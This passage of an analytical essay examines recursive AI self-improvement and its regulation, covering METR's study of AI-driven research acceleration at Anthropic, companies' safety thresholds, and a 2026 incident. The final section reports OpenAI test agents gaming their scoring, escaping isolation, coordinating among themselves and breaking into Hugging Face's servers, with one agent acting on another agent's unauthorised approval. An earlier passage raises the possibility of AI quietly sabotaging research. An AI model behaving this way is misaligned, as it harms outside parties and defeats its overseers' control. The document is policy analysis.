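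Salib's argument is stronger for training a new model than for rewriting a scaffold. A new scaffold around a frozen model leaves most of whatever goals the model has in place, so even a system that could choose would have little reason to refuse it. Training a new model is riskier for the system. Salib suggests that such systems might sabotage research by adding bugs or spoiling data, so if he is right, developers should watch for quiet resistance as well as open refusal.

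### Why a licence fits badly

A licensing authority would struggle to keep up with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The SWE-bench run produced 80 agents in two weeks, about one every four hours, and roughly half of them were good enough to keep. Any agent in the archive could become the parent of the next, so approving only the current best version would leave most of the process unexamined.

Licensing the whole run would be more practical, but the authority would have to find it first. Zhang and colleagues released their code and used ordinary commercial models. Expense is a modest barrier at best, since testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5. Testing all 80 agents would therefore cost at most $400, plus the cost of writing the edits. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, others can copy it without running the search. One of the most productive edits let the agent find a passage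 and replace it, so a licence would again cover much harmless software.

The authority could put conditions on the companies that supply the models. These companies can see how customers use their services, though a self-editing agent may look much like any other coding agent. They cannot see how a model is used once someone downloads it and runs it privately.

Licensing is more workable when a system changes the weights or training procedure of a very large model, because few organisations have the necessary computing power and an authority would know which ones to check. A-Evolve-Training suggests that licensing won't always have this advantage. Its system ran the whole process by itself on a 30-billion-weight model, which is far smaller than the largest ones.

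## Coding tools inside an AI company: METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models in the world, uses Claude every day to work on its software, whereas the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine kept it out of real use. According to Anthropic, Claude's share of the code merged into the company's shared software was in the low single digits before February 2025 and passed 80% in May 2026. The share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

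These figures measure how much work Claude does, but not whether that work makes Anthropic's models improve faster, which is what matters for recursion. METR spent eleven weeks looking at the company's internal data to find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the speedup probably comes from AI.

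### Merged code and "led" work

Merged code is easy to count but only loosely related to progress. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes at least 640. At most 100 of Claude's lines can replace lines that people used to write, so at least 540 are extra. Some of the extra code may be valuable, but the team presumably already wrote its most important code when it worked by hand.

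Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in July 2026, argues that the eightfold increase is still informative. He calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. But this estimate covers only individual productivity, and a company's models don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

The 26% figure is closer to a measure of autonomy, since "leading" corresponds roughly to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, one step below full automation. Claude is leading when a researcher tells it to find out why a training run is unstable, then reads its diagnosis and approves the fix, but the researcher is leading if she chooses each test and asks Claude to write the code.

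Turning these ratings into a percentage requires deciding how to weight the tasks. If a team has ten tasks and Claude leads three that used to take a tenth of the team's time, Claude leads 30% of the work when counted by task and 10% when counted by the old hours. Counting current human hours would be worse, because people spend less time on a task once Claude takes it over, so greater automation could make the measured share fall. A legal threshold would have to fix the list of tasks and their weights in advance.

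It would also have to specify who does the rating. Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings behind the 26%. An outside evaluator could re-rate a random sample of the same work, which would at least show whether the company's ratings tend to be too high or too low.

### What METR could see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, including what the agents spent on each task, and figures for the computing used in different areas of training. The staff also saw records of Anthropic's training efficiency over time, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

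METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees on a wide but predefined range of topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met with METR frequently and helped with the data. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version. METR submitted a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. They did depend on it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for this kind of work, though companies including Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them.

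### From test scores to a doubling

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card (the technical report that accompanies a model).

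The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple version, a model with ability *c* should get this share of a benchmark of difficulty *d* right:

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*c* − *d*)</sup>)

A model whose ability matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model three units above scores 95%. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. They need this because old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

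To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots ability against time, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divides the second slope by the first. If the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR estimates that Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 has been 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

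Overall, METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It seems appropriate that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers scatter in the data but not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

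The result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which lacked some of these newer results, gave an acceleration of 1.7. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave 1.5 or more.

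The rising estimates could mean that progress is still accelerating, but they could also be partly noise, since few models fall after October 2025 and each new one can change the slope of the second line. Mowshowitz concedes that, without the internal models, someone could argue that there was one jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Todd considered a similar doubt in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in May 2026, when outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index.

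METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the causes simply add together and Anthropic's speed has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the company's speed would be about 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the share due to AI has grown.

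Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In Dean Ball's terms, AI that speeds up research by assisting people is weak recursion, and it may already have doubled the pace.

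### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates when asked about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had given about half that figure. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

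In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR reported roughly that kind of acceleration.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up coding or slows it down. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on Language Log, describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings.

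The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about what Claude does for engineers now. When METR tried to repeat it, developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't join a control group that had to work without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR believes AI is now making developers more productive, but it could no longer measure the gain reliably with this kind of trial.

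In a broader survey between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how AI had affected their work. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR has doubts about the size of these estimates too. They are much lower than the Slack figures, but the two surveys covered different people and different models, and the value of someone's work is not the same as their speed.

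Even if the figure of 12 is right, it can fit with a doubling for the company as a whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, then:

overall speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As an illustration, suppose 55% of the work at an AI company runs 12 times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days would still need 45 days for the unchanged part, plus 55/12 = 4.6 days for the rest. It would take about 50 days, so the company would be about twice as fast. The 55% is an invented number, chosen to show how the two claims can both be true. Other combinations work out very differently:

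| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 6 times as fast | AI makes it 12 times as fast | AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20.0 |

In the first row, doubling the speed of AI-assisted work from 6 to 12 hardly changes the total, while moving down the table changes it much more. If a model learned to do a job that had held everyone up, it could speed the company up a lot without scoring much better on the tasks it could already do. A regulator would therefore learn more from asking which jobs still require a person than from asking engineers how productive they feel.

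Anthropic called its bottleneck in human code review a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This bottleneck creates an incentive to review less carefully, because that is one of the quickest ways to speed up work.

Amdahl's law also simplifies by assuming that the company does the same work as before, only faster. In practice, staff with a very productive assistant start projects they would previously have skipped. Those projects may make them feel more productive while contributing little to the next model.

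### When the loop sustains itself

A company that has doubled its speed might keep accelerating or might settle at the new speed. The outcome depends on how much each gain contributes to the next, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* measures with its reproduction number:

*R* = *g*/*σ*

Here *g* is how strongly a gain in capability raises research productivity, and *σ* is how quickly further gains get harder to find. Suppose one step of progress makes research 6% more productive but makes the next step 5% harder. Then *R* is 1.2, and small gains amplify themselves. If the next step is 12% harder instead, *R* is 0.5, and small gains fade.

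With an *R* of 1.2, a first gain of 10% leads to gains of 12%, 14.4% and so on, all measured against the original speed. The gains keep growing for as long as *R* stays above 1, but it might not, since research could become harder more quickly later on. According to the paper, a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself imply endless growth.

A high speed today isn't much of a guide to *R*. Compare two imaginary companies. One gets a 50% boost from a new coding tool, with an *R* of 0.5. The other gets a 10% boost, with an *R* of 1.2. Their total gains over the original speed would be:

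| After this many rounds | Large first gain, *R* = 0.5 | Small first gain, *R* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 36% |
| 5 | 97% | 74% |
| 7 | 99% | 129% |

The company whose loop is leveling off looks more alarming for the first five rounds, and it ends up at double its old speed, almost exactly where METR puts Anthropic. METR's result could therefore come from either a loop that sustains itself or one that will soon level off. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure the acceleration repeatedly and check whether the increases were getting larger.

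The speed of growth also depends on delays, because an improved model contributes nothing to the next one until researchers have tested it and started using it. If that takes time *τ*, small gains can't grow at a rate faster than (ln *R*)/*τ*. With an *R* of 1.2 and a delay of six months, they would grow at most 1.2 times every six months, or 1.44 times a year. Halving the delay would raise the limit to about 2.1 times a year. A company shortens this delay by deploying new models internally as soon as it can, and a mandatory review before internal deployment would lengthen it.

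Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's November report weakens one reason for expecting a slowdown, though it doesn't overturn that judgment. METR saw no evidence that shortages of data, computing or new algorithmic ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

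Some readers have extrapolated much further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both calculations are useful for showing how little time there might be, but whether the acceleration compounds is disputed, and the 26% figure rests on a few months of data.

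### How far to trust the estimate

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a program or a marking scheme can check the answer. Companies can train models most easily on these tasks, so the index could rise quickly while the models improved more slowly at choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment was pointless. In June, Anthropic itself described Claude's judgement in choosing goals as weak. METR accepts that the focus on verifiable tasks could lead it to overestimate the acceleration, but it also has evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

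METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If the index rose by 10 points a year in that period but a normal pace would have been 12, a later rate of 19 would be an acceleration of 1.6 times, not 1.9. Uncutnews.ch's German summary of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists non-AI contributions to Anthropic's research among the other possible causes of overestimation. Among the reasons for underestimation, it includes signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

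Spending on inference (running a model after training) is harder to assess from outside. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Anthropic's agents might still score better because they spend more on each task. An agent that can make twenty attempts and pick the best will usually beat one that gets a single attempt. METR could check for this because it had data on what agents spent, but outsiders can't.

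If inference spending explains part of the gain, the gain may still be real for Anthropic, which can afford to run its models at a scale that customers can't. Peter Wildeford, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing on their models as the public does. This is a rough guess, but a large gap would mean that tests run through an ordinary public account could miss what a model does inside the company. If the gain relies on inference spending, the loop would also need a growing supply of chips, which would give regulators something physical to monitor.

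The redactions are the most serious problem. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need in order to estimate whether *R* is above 1. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

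McCandlish's argument has some merit, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to every competitor. But Anthropic benefits from this secrecy and also decided what to withhold. It isn't obvious which way its interests would bias the published evidence, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress may appeal to investors as much as it alarms regulators.

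The reaction of METR's staff offers some indirect reassurance. They had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research tends to get harder and progress depends so much on computing power. After seeing the internal data, most of those who worked on the project came to believe in a doubling, though they still disagreed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The staff's conclusion is more persuasive because it went against their expectations, but this is only a reason to trust METR's judgement and doesn't replace seeing the evidence.

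### What a rule would catch

A ban on using AI to improve AI would again cover ordinary coding tools, which are now used on a very large scale. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on the software-sharing site GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. An inspector would have to decide which code changes at an AI company helped train a model and which did something unrelated, such as fixing the billing system.

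A licence for releasing a model would come too late, because Anthropic was already using unreleased models for its own research. Licensing each model before internal deployment would cover these models, but three finished training between July and October, so an authority would have had only weeks to examine each one. Even a thorough examination wouldn't reveal how much faster the company was working, because that depends on how hundreds of people use the model and which tasks still slow them down.

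An autonomy threshold based on "led" work would have caught the rapid rise in Claude's share if the company had reported often enough. With annual reports, a regulator might not have learned that the share had passed 10% or even 20% until well afterward. Quarterly reports would have given some warning. If the threshold covered only fully autonomous work, Anthropic could have doubled its speed without triggering it.

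Access and modification thresholds are harder to test against METR's study, which measured speed, not what Claude had permission to do. If a modification threshold covered any AI-written change to training software, Anthropic would probably cross it many times a day. If it covered only unreviewed changes, applying it would require knowing whether the reviewers, who are already the bottleneck, really read the code.

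Regulators could instead set a threshold on acceleration. This would apply however the company achieved the speedup and wouldn't need a definition of autonomy. Anthropic's own policy uses a version of this threshold, set at roughly double the earlier pace. On Cotra's reading, the company has already crossed it.

A threshold of 2 would be hard to apply to METR's estimate of 1.9, which has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would be just below the threshold if the rule used the best estimate, well above it if the rule used the interval's upper end, and further below it if the rule used the lower end. The rule would have to specify which figure counts, or the company and the regulator could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. It would also need to specify the baseline period and the index, and to include unreleased models. Even then, regulators could apply an acceleration threshold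 only in retrospect, because the slope takes several models to become clear.

Any of these rules would need someone who has access like METR's but depends less on the company's permission. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted evidence, and a duty to keep it confidential, could check METR's conclusions without publishing the roadmap that McCandlish worries about.

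## Company thresholds for AI that does AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic decided it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is part of a voluntary safety policy, one of twelve that AI companies had published by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In these policies, companies typically name abilities that could make a model dangerous and the precautions they will take once a model has them. They most often name help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

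Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds based on how much research AI can do and how fast AI is progressing. The dates below are for the versions described here.

| Company | How much research AI can do | How fast AI is progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automated research |
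| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: as helpful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

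METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace. That would be just short of Anthropic's speed condition and far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its staff would have to decide whether 1.9 times was "substantially" faster.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. METR notes that at the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The April 2025 version commits OpenAI to halting development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

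OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a long-standing company goal that isn't one of the framework's levels. The forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter definition that requires the intern to be autonomous. An intern is junior to the mid-career engineer in the High condition, but a researcher might get as much help from dozens of automated interns as from such an engineer. The framework doesn't specify how to compare the two, so OpenAI has to judge.

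Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds in its tests, which should give it some warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one of the levels for AI research, Google's internal councils review the safety case for deploying it, and the company tightens security around the weights. Since September 2025, this review has also covered large-scale use inside Google.

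According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model, lists both research levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report reaching one before the end of 2027.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic reaches its threshold if it meets either condition in the table. The speed condition is the one that now matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines twice the normal pace as making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to meet this condition. If more computing and better algorithms together make training 9 times as effective in a normal year, two such years would make it 81 times as effective. Anthropic would then have to achieve roughly that 81-fold gain in one year.

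The new pace has to be double each of two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose the company's fastest sustained pace without that help was 10 points a year on some index, but research has become harder and it would now manage only 6. If AI raises the pace to 12, that is double the first baseline but only 1.2 times the second, so the company would still need to reach 20 to meet the condition.

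Anthropic revised the condition in July 2026 partly to make this clear. It reasoned that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same rate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. However, the company in the example would depend on AI for half its progress, and people could lose control of that work without the overall pace doubling.

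Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing, is a substantial cause of the doubling. These causes are hard to separate. Ball points out that AI research increasingly runs on inference computing, which every leading company has expanded enormously. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running ten times as many agents, it would be using both more automation and more computing. This would probably still count, since automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause.

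Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on the company's risk reports and any resulting development plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

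### From the February risk report to the November determination

Anthropic had trouble showing that it was below the threshold well before it decided that it had crossed it. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

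Besides the weaknesses in the staff survey and the neglect of acceleration before full automation, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it.

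METR published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It had recommended that Anthropic look for leading indicators, which can show a change before it appears in finished models. Anthropic's August report cited leading indicators, which suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with this calculation, but readers could not have known from it how close the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant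 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Anthropic made its next disclosures in documents for investors, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Companies can be sued for misleading investors about a serious risk, so these documents carry more legal weight than a voluntary policy. In its first public filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. At that point it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

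On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed.

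ETV Bharat reported that on 5 November Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's status under the policy. The filing gave investors the main answer before then, but little of the reasoning. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. By 12 November, he had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR saw some forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic had redacted them.

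### What the determination requires

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to fund ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its own search for ways around its safeguards until that search outperforms the participants in its bug bounty programs. It plans to publish its findings in risk reports, subject to outside review.

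Some duties apply to a model and not to the company as a whole. If a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of the report. The company believes Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold, so it could argue that this duty hasn't begun, though its broader plan includes outside review anyway.

Anthropic also recommends much stronger precautions for the whole industry. It says a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by the most capable states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

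Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to slow down. It promises to delay development as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Anthropic would struggle to show that the first situation applies, because OpenAI also claims rapid progress. The second wouldn't apply if even one of those competitors couldn't make a strong case for safety.

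On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

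A 14-day wait makes little difference, even if all of it adds to the time between rounds of improvement. In the earlier example, each gain leads to another 1.2 times as large six months later, so the gains can grow at most 1.44-fold a year. Adding 14 days to each round lowers this limit to about 1.40, while adding 90 days lowers it to about 1.28. A short wait could still be useful if staff spend it testing the model before it starts work on its successor.

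### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy used to require the company to halt training once a model crossed a set threshold, unless Anthropic was sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy tied each level of capability to the precautions needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic removed the pledge to halt training when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

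The company's main reason was competition. It argues that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Amodei also believes that AI can be built safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

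The argument about competition is reasonable for a company that is slightly ahead or behind, because a competitor could quickly take its place. But every leading company can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective problem. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

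The old pledge was also less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Still, outsiders can easily see when a company breaks or withdraws a clear pledge. They would find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic had broken the new commitment, because they would first have to know whether it had "clear evidence" about its competitors.

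### Thresholds that move or trigger late

Anthropic has changed its research threshold repeatedly. An earlier version of the policy applied to AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, and by July the equivalent threshold was AI that could replace its entire research staff.

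The condition therefore became much harder to meet just as models were approaching the old one. Anthropic kept the precautions attached to it, since it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It also had a good reason to clarify the speed condition in April, because some readers thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to meet it. But a regulator would have to explain such changes in public and might have to defend them in court, whereas Anthropic only had to consult the trust and get its board's approval.

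In an older example, from 2024, Anthropic finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were less informative. This may be true, but a company that can move its own deadlines will find it hard to prove that it changed them for that reason.

Companies also have a lot of control over what they report. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz values Anthropic's risk reports but thinks an unwilling company could probably game any reporting requirement. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's AI safety law and another, its own policy, "for real". Anthropic says it handles legal requirements separately to keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most serious.

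OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's speed conditions have a different weakness. They apply only after research has accelerated. If OpenAI takes "several months" to mean three, then at five times the 2024 pace it would make fifteen months' worth of progress before it met the condition. It could reach the Critical threshold sooner by building a superhuman research scientist, but it might achieve the same speedup with many less capable agents.

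Anthropic can act earlier because its condition includes an expected doubling, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. A regulator could require companies to submit their forecasts in confidence, then compare them with what happened. This wouldn't prevent bad forecasts, but it would show whether a company kept predicting that it would stay just below the threshold.

Anthropic's policy also has an autonomy threshold that is easier to apply than the doubling test. If the company uses a model internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, its next risk report has to cover that model, even if the public can't use it. An inspector could check this against the company's records without estimating how fast AI is progressing.

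A separate condition in the policy combines autonomy with access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of pursuing goals and concealing what they do. Anthropic's risk reports must describe these systems and how the company monitors them. An AI system could meet this condition without speeding up research, because the danger is that it could use its access for sabotage.

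## What agents can reach: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. They weren't improving themselves or building a successor, but the incident matters for recursive self-improvement because agents that do AI research inside AI companies have similar access, and sometimes more.

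### The test and the attack

In each of the 898 tasks in the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited, which the test's designers hadn't realised. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in the versions it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

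METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials, which let a user or program into a system. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

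The agents seem to have wanted to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how the agents got their answers.

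Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but carried on when a different agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go ahead. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Many were so long that the team relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that the report discloses any other removals important to its conclusions. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who noticed the problem comes mostly from OpenAI.

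### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents had done | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Used an internal service as a message board during a cybersecurity test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
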